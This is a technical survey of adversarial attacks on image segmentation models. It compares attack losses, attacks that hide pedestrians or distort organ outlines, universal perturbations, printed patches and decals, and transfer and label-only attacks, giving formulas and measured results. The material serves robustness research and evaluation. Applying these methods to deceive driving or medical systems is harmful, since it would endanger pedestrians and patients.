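| Attack (accuracy left at 12/255) | Croce and colleagues | Agnihotri and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD with sigmoid | 56.6% (plain PGD) | 47.4% | |
| CosPGD with softmax | | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% (plain PGD) | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | | 38.4% |
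| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | | 31.5% |

About 9 of the 22 points between 56.6% and 34.6% come from the optimiser and about 13 from the softmax. SegPGD, which involves no choice between sigmoid and softmax, also improved by about 9 points with the better optimiser, which supports the estimate for the optimiser. Both papers used the improved optimiser for the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses, and their results for these differ by no more than 0.2 points, so differences in the model or the images are unlikely to matter. Matyasko and colleagues don't specify whether their CosPGD uses sigmoid or softmax, but their result matches the softmax version exactly.

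Using the same optimiser for every loss changes the earlier ranking. Croce and colleagues reported that Jensen-Shannon left a lower pixel accuracy than CosPGD in all 18 of their settings, but CosPGD now has the better average rank. Masked cross-entropy's lead over CosPGD at 12/255 shrinks from 25 points to 3. Their criticism of plain cross-entropy still holds, because even with the improved optimiser it left pixel accuracy at 53.1%, more than 14 points above every other loss in the comparison.

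Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses in 21 settings, made up of seven models at three budgets each. They ranked the attacks in every setting, with 1 as the strongest, and averaged the ranks:

| Loss | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
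| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and in 13 for mIoU. The sweep was chosen on separate images and then left unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on tuning each case. However, some of the differences were small. On the robust PASCAL VOC model, TsallisPGD left 72.8% at 8/255 and SegPGD 73.0%. When Croce and colleagues repeated their attacks on a model of the same kind with three random seeds, the results for single losses varied by up to 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 could be chance. TsallisPGD also lost in some settings. On a Cityscapes model at 1/255, it left 4.1% and masked cross-entropy left 2.7%. Cross-entropy clearly ranks last, but the order of the best three or four attacks is much less certain. TsallisPGD is a sensible default if there is time for only one attack.

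ALMA prox, the minimal-perturbation attack that requires 99% of pixels to be misclassified, is harder to rank because an attack's performance on an ordinary model is evidently a poor guide to its performance on a robust one. Croce and colleagues compared ALMA prox with masked cross-entropy on 160 PASCAL VOC images, using the same 99% criterion. The two performed similarly on an ordinary model. On a robust model at 32/255, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images, while masked cross-entropy succeeded on all of them with fewer steps.

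Different losses cause errors on different pixels and images, so a full evaluation combines several attacks. When Matyasko and colleagues combined the results of several fixed values of q, the robust PASCAL VOC model's accuracy at 12/255 fell to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for the best fixed value and 30.7% for the sweep.

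## What can an attacker aim for when the output is a whole map?

An attacker who targets a classifier can choose only which wrong label the image gets. With a segmentation model, the attacker can try to corrupt as much of the map as possible, impose a different map, erase one class, or redraw the outline of an organ in a medical scan. For the last two goals, most of the output has to stay the same, because an absurd map would alert anyone who looks at it.

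Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, wrote an objective for erasing a class that also covers the other goals:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\omega\sum_{a\in C}L(u_a,t_a)+(1-\omega)\sum_{a\in P}L(u_a,m_a)$$

C is the set of pixels to change, and P is the set to preserve. At pixel a, u_a is the model's output on the attacked image, t_a is the label the attacker wants, and m_a is the label the model predicts on the clean image. The preservation term uses this prediction because the attacker has the model but not the correct map. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the relative priority of the two terms.

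| Goal | Term for pixels to change | Term for pixels to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the whole map | −L(u_a, y_a) for all pixels, where y_a is the correct label | None |
| Impose a chosen map | L(u_a, t_a) for all pixels | None |
| Erase a class | L(u_a, t_a) for pixels predicted as that class, where t_a is a plausible substitute | L(u_a, m_a) for all other pixels |
| Redraw an outline | L(u_a, t_a) for pixels between the old and new outlines | L(u_a, m_a) for all other pixels |

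On ordinary models, even the second goal requires only a small perturbation. Croce and colleagues show an ADE20K photograph in which one perturbation of 2/255 makes an ordinary model label the scene "grass" and another makes it label the scene "sky". The same attacks barely change the map produced by their adversarially trained model. These examples are illustrations, though, and the paper's measurements over whole datasets all use untargeted attacks.

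### Erasing pedestrians

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to hide all pedestrians in Cityscapes images from an early segmentation network, FCN-8s. For each pixel the network had labelled "person", they set the target to the class of the nearest pixel with a different label, so that the surrounding road or wall would fill the gap. They aimed to keep the labels of all other pixels unchanged. The attack took about a dozen steps at a perturbation budget of 10/255 and weighted every pixel equally.

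On average, over 85% of the person pixels changed class and over 97% of the other pixels kept theirs. Both figures compare the attacked prediction with the clean one, so pedestrians that the network had already missed don't count. Whether the result would deceive an emergency braking system depends on how the system handles the remaining person pixels, which may be scattered specks or one complete person.

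Fischer and colleagues also kept only the part of each finished perturbation that lay on the pedestrians. At small perturbation budgets, this hid fewer person pixels than the full perturbation did, but at larger budgets it hid about as many. Much of the effect therefore comes from the pattern on the pedestrians. An attack optimized for only those pixels from the start might hide even more.

### One perturbation for all images

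Each of these perturbations is computed for a single image, so an attacker would need a new one for every video frame. The same four researchers, Metzen and colleagues, looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any image. It was not obvious that one existed for segmentation, because each output pixel depends on a large region of the image. These regions overlap, so the attacker cannot choose the pattern separately for each pixel.

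Their method averages the gradient of the objective J over m training images before each step:

$$\delta^{n+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{n}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x J\left(f(x^{k}+\delta^{n}),t^{k}\right)\right)\right)$$

The attacker does not need correct labels, because the targets come from the model's own predictions or from one fixed map. Once the pattern is finished, the attacker only has to add it to a new image.

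Metzen and colleagues tested two goals on an FCN-8s with a clean IoU of 64.8%. The first was to make every image produce the same map, taken from an unrelated street scene. Such an attack could make a surveillance camera keep reporting an empty room. The second was to remove the pedestrians from each map and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives the results on validation images that were not used to compute the pattern.

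| Budget | 2/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map: pixels that match the target | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Other pixels preserved | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

Some of the agreement with the fixed map would probably exist without an attack, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. This overlap matters more for the 60.9% than for the 96.3%. The patterns for a fixed map also resemble their target, with horizontal and vertical edges where it contains buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network one of these patterns alone as input, it predicted a map close to the target.

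Erasing pedestrians with a universal pattern disturbed the rest of the map more than using a separate perturbation for each image. At 10/255, the universal pattern changed the predicted labels of 14% of the pixels that should have stayed the same, compared with under 3% for the per-image perturbations of Fischer and colleagues, though the two networks were not identical. The resulting maps looked patchy, and Metzen and colleagues thought a closer look would probably raise suspicion.

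The weight ω controls this trade-off. With equal weights, the pattern hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels but preserved 96% of the others. Raising ω to 0.9 hid 70% and preserved 94%, and the value used for the table, 0.9999, hid 92% and preserved 86%. Such an extreme weight makes sense because pedestrians are small. If they cover 1% of an image, equal weights give the other pixels 99 times as much total weight as the pedestrian pixels. Setting ω to 0.9999 reverses this, giving the pedestrian pixels about 100 times as much as the others.

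Cross-entropy suits targeted attacks better than untargeted ones, where it spends much of the perturbation on pixels that are already misclassified. In a targeted attack, which lowers the loss towards the target, the pixels furthest from their target class contribute most to the gradient, as the attacker wants. But hundreds of thousands of pixels that have already reached their target can still outweigh the few that haven't. Metzen and colleagues therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once its target class has a probability above 0.75.

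The patterns carried over to other data better than to other networks. On CamVid, another street dataset, the pedestrian pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the rest. When applied to PSPNet, a different network, the fixed-map pattern lowered IoU with the correct maps from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output mostly failed to match the attacker's target, with an IoU of only 9.5%.

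According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Mopuri and colleagues showed that a universal perturbation computed without training images also works on segmentation and depth estimation. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) cites three papers on universal perturbations that attack a chosen group of classes and limit the effect on the others. Halmosi and colleagues summarise that paper's own attacks as keeping the predicted scene meaningful, for example by only deleting some elements. As a defence, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes shared adversarial training, which hardens segmentation models specifically against universal perturbations.

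### Redrawing an organ

In medical imaging, an attacker has a reason to make small, precise changes to the outlines that a model draws, because doctors may measure them. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), which claims to be the first study of adversarial examples for both classification and segmentation in medical imaging, mainly compared architectures. It concluded that dense blocks and skip connections, which pass features directly between layers, make segmentation networks more robust, but it predates the stronger segmentation attacks.

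Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, turned to chosen outlines. Their adaptive segmentation mask attack makes the model draw a mask of the attacker's choice. They report a high IoU between the prediction and the chosen mask, with a perturbation that is mostly invisible. The attack has no fixed budget and instead adds the size of the perturbation to the loss:

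$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2+c\sum_a L(u_a,t_a)$$

A larger c favours reaching the target mask over keeping the perturbation faint. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) argue in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that the attack produces unnecessarily large perturbations because it fixes c at 1.

*Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021) describes an attack on networks that outline the heart, lungs and clavicles in chest X-rays. Almost imperceptible noise reliably made state-of-the-art networks draw the heart as a heart symbol. Producing this anatomically impossible shape didn't appear to need more noise than an untargeted attack built on the same method. The study also tested black-box versions, computed on a surrogate network trained on a different subset of the images.

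Making a model output a heart symbol demonstrates control, but any doctor would notice it. Making it draw a patient's heart slightly too wide is more worrying, and a high IoU with the target mask is weak evidence that such an attack succeeded. Suppose the model draws a round organ with a radius of 50 pixels and the attacker wants 55. The two discs already have an IoU of 50²/55², or 83%, before any attack, and only the ring between the two circles, about 1,650 pixels, needs to change. A better measure would be the share of pixels in the ring that changed, together with the share of pixels outside it that stayed the same.

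### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Minimum-norm attacks fix the damage instead of the budget. In its strictest form, their problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_k u_{ak}\ne y_a\ \text{ for every pixel } a$$

The attacked image must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. This problem has one misclassification constraint for a classifier, but more than two million for a full-size Cityscapes image of 2048 by 1024 pixels. Classification attacks that tune one penalty weight by trial and error cannot balance that many. Nearly every attack also fails on a few pixels, so Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified.

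The ALMA prox attack takes 500 steps. Each step measures how far every pixel is from being misclassified, combines these values into a penalty, changes the image to reduce the penalty, and then shrinks the perturbation.

The ALMA prox attack requires a quantity d to be slightly below zero at every pixel. This quantity is the difference of logits ratio from AutoAttack with its sign reversed. ALMA prox uses it in place of the predicted label, which has no useful gradient because it jumps from one class to another. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, d is 0.5 if the first class is correct and −0.5 if the second is.

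**Augmented Lagrangian penalties.** Each pixel has its own multiplier μ and parameter ρ, which turn d into a penalty:

$$P(d,\rho,\mu)=\begin{cases}\mu d+\mu\rho d^2+\tfrac16\rho^2d^3&\text{if } d\ge 0\\[4pt]\dfrac{\mu d}{1-\max(1,\rho)\,d}&\text{if } d<0\end{cases}$$

With the starting values μ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the slope of the penalty is 1.01 at d = 0.5 and 0.44 at d = −0.5, so a pixel that has already flipped has less than half as much influence on the gradient as one that has not. Like the weighted losses for fixed-budget attacks, this focuses the attack on pixels that are still correct, but flipped pixels keep enough influence to help prevent them from flipping back. After every step, the attack also raises μ for pixels that remain correct and lowers it for those that are safely wrong. It applies a shared weight between 0.1 and 1 to all pixels, which it raises while fewer than 99% of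 them are wrong and lowers otherwise.

**Constraint masking** excludes the pixels that are hardest to attack, whose multipliers would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. The attack can do this because it needs to succeed on only 99% of the labelled pixels. It starts with all of them and gradually drops those with the largest d, until at the last step it ignores up to 1%, or about 21,000 pixels in a full Cityscapes image. In an ablation on one Cityscapes model, masking made the perturbations only slightly smaller.

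**The proximal step.** Plain gradient descent handles the ℓ∞ norm badly, because the norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation and ignores all the others. ALMA prox therefore uses the gradient only for the penalties. It then replaces the resulting perturbation δ with the solution of a separate small problem:

$$\min_{p}\;\tfrac12\|p-\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\|p\|_\infty$$

subject to the image staying valid. The first term keeps p close to δ and the second reduces its largest entry. The solution clips every entry to a common limit β, so the only unknown is β, and a search that repeatedly narrows an interval finds it in at most 29 rounds. For example, take a perturbation with entries 8, 7 and 3 and let λ be 3. The best limit is 6, because it cuts 2 from the first entry and 1 from the second, a total of exactly λ. The result is 6, 6 and 3. All the largest entries come down together,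 and the smaller one keeps its value.

### Results against earlier attacks

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA prox with DAG, with two minimum-norm attacks adapted from classification (FMN and PDPGD), and with PGD. To find a minimum norm with PGD, they ran it for 40 steps at each of 13 budgets chosen by binary search. The table gives the median perturbation in units of 1/255 for DeepLabV3+, a widely used network. The target for PASCAL VOC was a map with only background. For Cityscapes, it was a map of the most common label at each position in the training set, smoothed to look like a plausible street.

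| Attack | PASCAL VOC, untargeted | PASCAL VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
| PGD, difference of logits ratio | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.97 | 255 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 14.51 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

A failed attack counts as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images. The median can also be low even when an attack fails on many images. FMN's median on PASCAL VOC is 0.46, but its average is 38.34 because it failed on some images. ALMA prox has an average of 0.34 there, close to its median.

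The gap to DAG, a factor of 26 for untargeted attacks on Cityscapes, is unsurprising because DAG adds gradient steps until enough pixels are wrong and never shrinks the resulting perturbation. The lead over the best classification attack adapted to segmentation is smaller, a factor of 1.4 on PASCAL VOC and 4.4 on Cityscapes.

PGD with cross-entropy performs far better when it has a target. On PASCAL VOC, this may be partly because the goal is easier, since background already covers 74% of the pixels and only the rest have to change. But on Cityscapes, where ALMA prox needs a perturbation almost five times as large with a target as without one, PGD still improves from failing on most images to a median perturbation of 3.49. The likely reason is that, as described above, a target makes cross-entropy favour the pixels that still have to change, which it doesn't do in an untargeted attack.

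ALMA prox reduced this Cityscapes model's mIoU to 2.1% with perturbations below 0.55/255 on every image. Rony and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 50% that Arnab and colleagues had reported at 1/255, though for older networks. They also attacked DDC-AT, a model trained partly on attacked images. The median perturbation ALMA prox needed was 0.78/255 on PASCAL VOC and 0.81/255 on Cityscapes, compared with 12.05/255 and 16.99/255 for DAG, so the model was much less robust than the DAG results suggested.

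Perturbations this small measure a model's sensitivity, but an attacker may not be able to use them, because rounding to whole pixel values would erase a change of 0.24. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images. The search is also slow, taking about 160 seconds per Cityscapes image for this network.

### Why an attack can look weak on the other test

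The largest possible share of wrong pixels in an image depends on the perturbation budget ε. A fixed-budget attack estimates that share at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack estimates the smallest ε at which the share reaches a chosen level, such as 99%.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose that at 4/255 an attacker can corrupt 60% of the pixels in model A's output and 95% in model B's, but needs 20/255 to reach 99% on A and 30/255 on B. Model A is more robust at the fixed budget, while model B is more robust by minimum norm. The fixed budget is more relevant if the attacker can make only faint changes and partial damage is dangerous. The minimum norm shows how much disturbance a model tolerates before its output is almost entirely wrong, but not how much damage smaller perturbations do.

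An attack that works with a large perturbation may fail when that perturbation is scaled down to fit a smaller budget. Halmosi and colleagues included ALMA prox and DAG in an evaluation with a budget of 8/255 and scaled down any perturbation that exceeded it. If an attack needs 32/255 to make the model misclassify 99% of pixels, scaling shrinks every entry to a quarter of its value, and the attack was not optimised to work at that size. Croce and colleagues also begin their attack above the intended budget, but they continue to optimise after each reduction.

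On an ordinary Cityscapes model, scaling made little difference because a perturbation of 8/255 was more than enough to break the model. ALMA prox reduced the mIoU averaged over images to 1.87%, and the Jensen-Shannon attack reduced it to 0.67%. On an adversarially trained model with a clean score of 33.37%, ALMA prox reduced it to 30.86% and the Jensen-Shannon attack to 17.15%, while with DAG it was 33.51%, slightly above the clean score.

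The reverse comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage because its computing time is divided among 13 budgets in runs of 40 steps, whereas Croce and colleagues use 300 steps for one budget. A run that falls just short of 99% also counts as a failure.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain ALMA prox's poor results on robust models, because at 32/255 it did clearly worse than masked cross-entropy even under its own 99% criterion. Its default step size may be part of the reason. Each step moves a pixel value by roughly 0.26/255 at first and 0.03/255 at the end, so even 500 steps can reach 32/255 only if most of them move the pixel in the same direction. These settings suit ordinary models, which fail below 1/255, but a fair test on a robust model would probably need larger steps.

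## Can segmentation be attacked with printed patches or without access to the model?

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can compute the model's gradients and edit every pixel after the camera has taken the picture. Even a universal perturbation covers the whole image. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually has neither kind of access. They can put up a poster or a sticker, but it changes only part of the scene, and they probably have to design it using a different model from the one in the car.

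### Changing labels from a distance

A poster on a wall does little harm unless it changes the labels of the road or of a pedestrian next to it. Whether it can depends on how much of the image the network uses to label a pixel. Modern networks use a large part of the image, because an object's surroundings help to identify it.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured this effect. Their attack resembles the one for erasing a class, but a mask M confines the perturbation to an area that doesn't overlap the target region F:

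$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{a\in F}L\big(u_a(x+M\odot\delta),t_a\big)+\sum_{a\notin F}L\big(u_a(x+M\odot\delta),m_a\big)$$

One attack on Cityscapes images of 512 by 1024 pixels perturbed only static areas, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the model relabel moving objects as the nearest background class. Further tests kept the perturbation at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels away from every moving object. Another test used a single patch, trained for the centre of all images, and counted how many labels it changed across the image.

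| Network | How it uses context | Clean mIoU | Target pixels relabelled at a distance of 0 / 50 / 100 / 150 pixels | Labels changed by a patch covering 2.3% / 9% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Limited surroundings | 0.66 | 64 / 2 / 0 / 0% | 4 / 18% |
| DRN | Widened convolutions | 0.64 | 86 / 22 / 3 / 1% | 8 / 28% |
| DANet | Attention between positions | 0.67 | 90 / 81 / 43 / 10% | 10 / 42% |
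| PSPNet | Averages over regions of several sizes | 0.73 | 90 / 73 / 60 / 23% | 11 / 83% |
| PSANet | Links every position to all others | 0.72 | 90 / 71 / 65 / 47% | 60 / 90% |

The attack stops once it has relabelled 90% of the target pixels, so 90% is the maximum. At a distance of 100 pixels, it relabelled 65% of the target pixels on PSANet but had no effect on FCN.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but context is the likelier cause, because DRN is more vulnerable than FCN despite being slightly less accurate. The central patch is also quite visible. In their attack-detection tests, the perturbation inside such a patch reached 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 77/255.

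Another version of the attack selects where to perturb the image by using a penalty that shrinks most blocks of the perturbation to zero. Its results are harder to trust because the paper prints identical values for FCN and PSANet on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, probably because of a copying error.

### From the screen to the street

A printed patch has to work from different distances and in different light. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, used expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that averages the loss over many simulated views:

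$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\zeta,\eta}\left[L\big(f(g(x,\zeta(\delta),\eta)),y\big)\right]$$

Here g pastes the patch δ into the image x, ζ changes the patch's appearance (for instance by adding noise), and η sets its size and position. On Cityscapes, the patch varied between 80% and 120% of its normal size and moved by up to half its width or height. Two further loss terms favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

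Their main addition is a loss that ignores the pixels covered by the patch and splits the others into those the model still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong. It scales the gradient of each group to length 1 before combining them:

$$\nabla L=\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{correct}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{correct}}\|_2}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\|_2}$$

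The weight γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that the model still classifies correctly. If that share is 90%, the correctly classified pixels get nine times the weight of the misclassified ones, however large the losses on the misclassified pixels are. As more pixels are misclassified, the weight shifts towards them. SegPGD makes a similar shift on a fixed schedule, while γ depends on the attack's actual progress. In attacks on ICNet with EOT, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

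Nesti and colleagues pasted large adversarial patches into Cityscapes images. A patch optimized with EOT and covering 8.6% of the image reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 1%. With a random patch of the same size, which hides just as much of the scene, mIoU was 67%.

They next tested three faster networks in the CARLA driving simulator, which rendered the patches on billboards of 3.75 by 7.5 metres. They also made scene-specific patches, using the exact positions of the billboard and camera instead of random placements. The table gives the loss in mIoU, in percentage points, compared with a random patch. All patches are 150 by 300 pixels, and the CARLA figures are averages over three billboards.

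| Network | Cityscapes, no EOT | Cityscapes, EOT | CARLA, no EOT | CARLA, EOT | CARLA, scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Average | 19.3 | 12.7 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Patches made without EOT were the strongest on Cityscapes but almost useless in the simulator. EOT patches kept a little over a third of their effect there on average, ranging from about a fifth for BiSeNet to nine tenths for DDRNet. These shares are rough, because the networks had extra training on CARLA images and the billboards didn't always fill as much of the view as the pasted patches. Nesti and colleagues say the scene-specific attack beat EOT in almost every case, but to two decimals, the networks' mIoU was lower under the scene-specific attack in four of the nine cases, equal in four and higher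 in one.

For the real-world test, the researchers collected 1,000 dashboard camera images in their city, optimised an EOT patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. The poster changed a sizeable area of the predicted map, which a random poster did not, but distant parts of the map stayed the same. The effect also weakened with distance from the camera. They report no mIoU for these scenes, so the percentage of the digital effect that survived is unknown. They conclude that the results call into question how much such attacks matter for driving in practice.

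### Printed decals seen from above

In a newer physical test, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied decals on vehicle roofs. They optimised a 2 metre square decal on rendered aerial images, with full access to one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one object detector. They printed and scanned 216 colours to find which ones their printer could reproduce, and restricted the attack to those. They also removed detail too fine for a camera to capture from the air.

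The success rate counts only views in which the model finds the vehicle with an IoU of at least 0.5 when the decal is absent. In simulation, the decal made SegFormer-B0 miss the vehicle in 12.7% of these views. An unoptimised cargo design of the same size did so in 0.1%, but a plain grey square did so in 8.2%. Most of the effect may therefore come from covering the roof with something that doesn't look like a vehicle.

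The researchers then put scaled-down decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. The attack never succeeded, but they calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% predicted by simulation. At the usual 95% confidence level, that bound corresponds to 21 attempts. If the true rate were 12.1%, all 21 attempts would fail about 7% of the time, so the test was too small to show whether the attack fails in print or works as well as in simulation.

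Shrestha and colleagues also looked into why the decal's effect stayed so local. They compared four patches on 24 simulated views and measured how many vehicle pixels the model lost beneath the patch and elsewhere:

| Patch | Lost beneath the patch | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One patch for all vehicles and views, printable | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| One patch for all vehicles and views, any colours | 34.1% | 6.5% |
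| Separate patch for each view, printable | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Separate patch for each view, any colours | 48.4% | 47.0% |

A patch can evidently affect SegFormer-B0's output well beyond the patch's edges, but it is difficult to find one pattern that does this for every vehicle, height and angle. Nakka and Salzmann had an easier task with their indirect attacks, because they computed most of them separately for each image and always put their universal patch in the same place.

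Other physical tests of aerial patches have mostly targeted object detectors. Of three that Shrestha and colleagues discuss, one reported that the attack also worked on real vehicles, while two found it much harder to carry out, or weaker, than in digital tests.

### Designing the attack on another model

A transfer attack starts from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained a 200-by-200-pixel patch on each of seven networks and tested it on all seven. Compared with a random patch, each patch lowered the mIoU of the network it was trained on by between 3.5 points (ICNet) and 38.5 points (BiSeNetV2). None lowered the mIoU of any other network by more than 0.23 points, even among the three sizes of PIDNet.

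Patches mostly changed nearby labels on the six convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer. On SegFormer, a transformer that compares distant parts of the image directly, the changes reached far-off regions. Distant patches can still affect some convolutional networks, including PSPNet and PSANet.

The results for the roof decal are less reassuring. Shrestha and colleagues optimised it on SegFormer-B0, but it made DeepLabV3 miss 76.8% of vehicles, compared with 17.3% for the unoptimised design. It made SegFormer-B2, a larger version of the surrogate, miss only 1.7%, so similarity to the surrogate was a poor predictor of success here. A decal on the vehicle also has an advantage over a patch in the middle of the image, because it covers part of the object it is meant to hide.

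*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why transfer may be harder for segmentation than for classification. First, a network can use context to correct a mistake. If a perturbation disturbs the pixels of a motorcycle, the network can still infer the motorcycle from the rider above it. Second, segmentation networks collect context in different ways, so a perturbation fitted to one network's features may miss those that another relies on. The first reason seems to conflict with Nakka and Salzmann's view that context spreads the damage. Both can be true, because an attacker with access to the network's gradients can design a perturbation that exploits context, whereas context is more likely to correct the effects of a perturbation made without those gradients.

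Song and colleagues support the first reason by showing that their attack was more successful after they removed the background from images. They don't measure the same effect for classifiers, so they haven't tested the comparison between the two tasks.

Their attack, SegTrans, tries to stop the perturbation from depending on the whole scene. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. It makes five such copies at each step and maximises their total loss on the surrogate f_s:

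$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^{5}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\left(f_s\big((x+\delta)\odot m_j\big),y\right)$$

Each mask m_j gives the surrogate a different set of fragments, so a perturbation that works under every mask can't depend on one arrangement of objects.

The experiments combined four segmentation designs (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+) with three backbones, the networks that extract features from the image, and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. Using FCN with a ResNet50 backbone as the surrogate, SegTrans reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet101 backbone from 75.6% to 13.0% on PASCAL VOC, while PGD reduced it only to 37.7%. Song and colleagues call the drop in mIoU the "attack success rate", so their 62.6% here means 62.6 percentage points, not 62.6% of images or pixels.

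The next table shows the average drop across the 12 combinations in their comparison of attacks. The last column is the typical change to a pixel value, calculated from the image quality they report.

| Attack | Average drop in mIoU, points | Typical change, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 31.5 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| MI-FGSM (FGSM repeated with momentum) | 41.8 | 6.3 |
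| EBAD (several surrogates) | 43.0 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 51.6 | 7.6 |

SegPGD and CosPGD clearly beat PGD when the attacker has the model, but here they are barely better. SegTrans does best, but it uses almost the whole perturbation budget at almost every pixel, while PGD and EBAD use less than half of it. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because its perturbations are nearly as large, and SegTrans still beats it by about 10 points.

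The choice of surrogate matters more than Song and colleagues suggest. They write that SegTrans exceeds 50% across their 288 settings and that the surrogate has little impact, but their results go as low as 24.95. The backbone explains much of the variation. Against DeepLabV3+ on ResNet101, surrogates with the related ResNet50 backbone caused drops of 58 to 63 points on PASCAL VOC, whichever segmentation design they used. Surrogates with MobileNet, a smaller and quite different backbone, caused drops of only 25 to 38 points. An attacker who can guess the target's backbone therefore has a large advantage. All the models tested are convolutional, so we can infer little from the results about transfer to transformers.

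### Attacks that see only the predicted labels

An attacker without a good surrogate can query the target model directly. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the model returns only a label for each pixel, without probabilities. Many attacks of this kind on classifiers start with enough noise to make the label wrong, then reduce the noise for as long as the label stays wrong. Segmentation has no single label to check, and more and more pixels return to their correct class as the noise shrinks.

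Chen and colleagues' discrete linear attack starts from the clean image and keeps a change only if it lowers the mIoU. Each change raises or lowers the pixel values in whole rows or columns by the full perturbation budget. They chose thin lines because random changes to the whole image tended to undo one another, while coloured blocks were easy to see. The attack uses the first fifth of its queries to try random sets of lines. It then takes the best set and reverses the direction of the changes in smaller and smaller blocks, keeping each reversal that lowers the mIoU further.

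With 50 queries, the attack reduced PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 77.83% to 2.14%. Random noise, kept whenever it helped the attack, reduced it to only 48.81% after 50 queries and 47.18% after 200. The attack needs a reference map to calculate the mIoU, but the attacker could use the model's prediction on the clean image. Fifty queries are few for an online service, but outsiders don't normally have access to a car's label maps.

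*SegPAR* (2026) is also a label-only attack, but it changes only a small number of pixels, while earlier label-only attacks on segmentation mostly perturbed the whole image. It uses reinforcement learning to search for these pixels class by class.

### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object the user indicates with a point or a box, and an attacker may not know in advance which object that will be. SAM's masks also have no class labels, as *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) points out, so an attack can make a mask shrink, spread or disappear, but it can't turn "road" into "pavement". A sensible measure of an attack is the IoU between the masks with and without it, averaged over prompts that the attacker didn't use to compute it.

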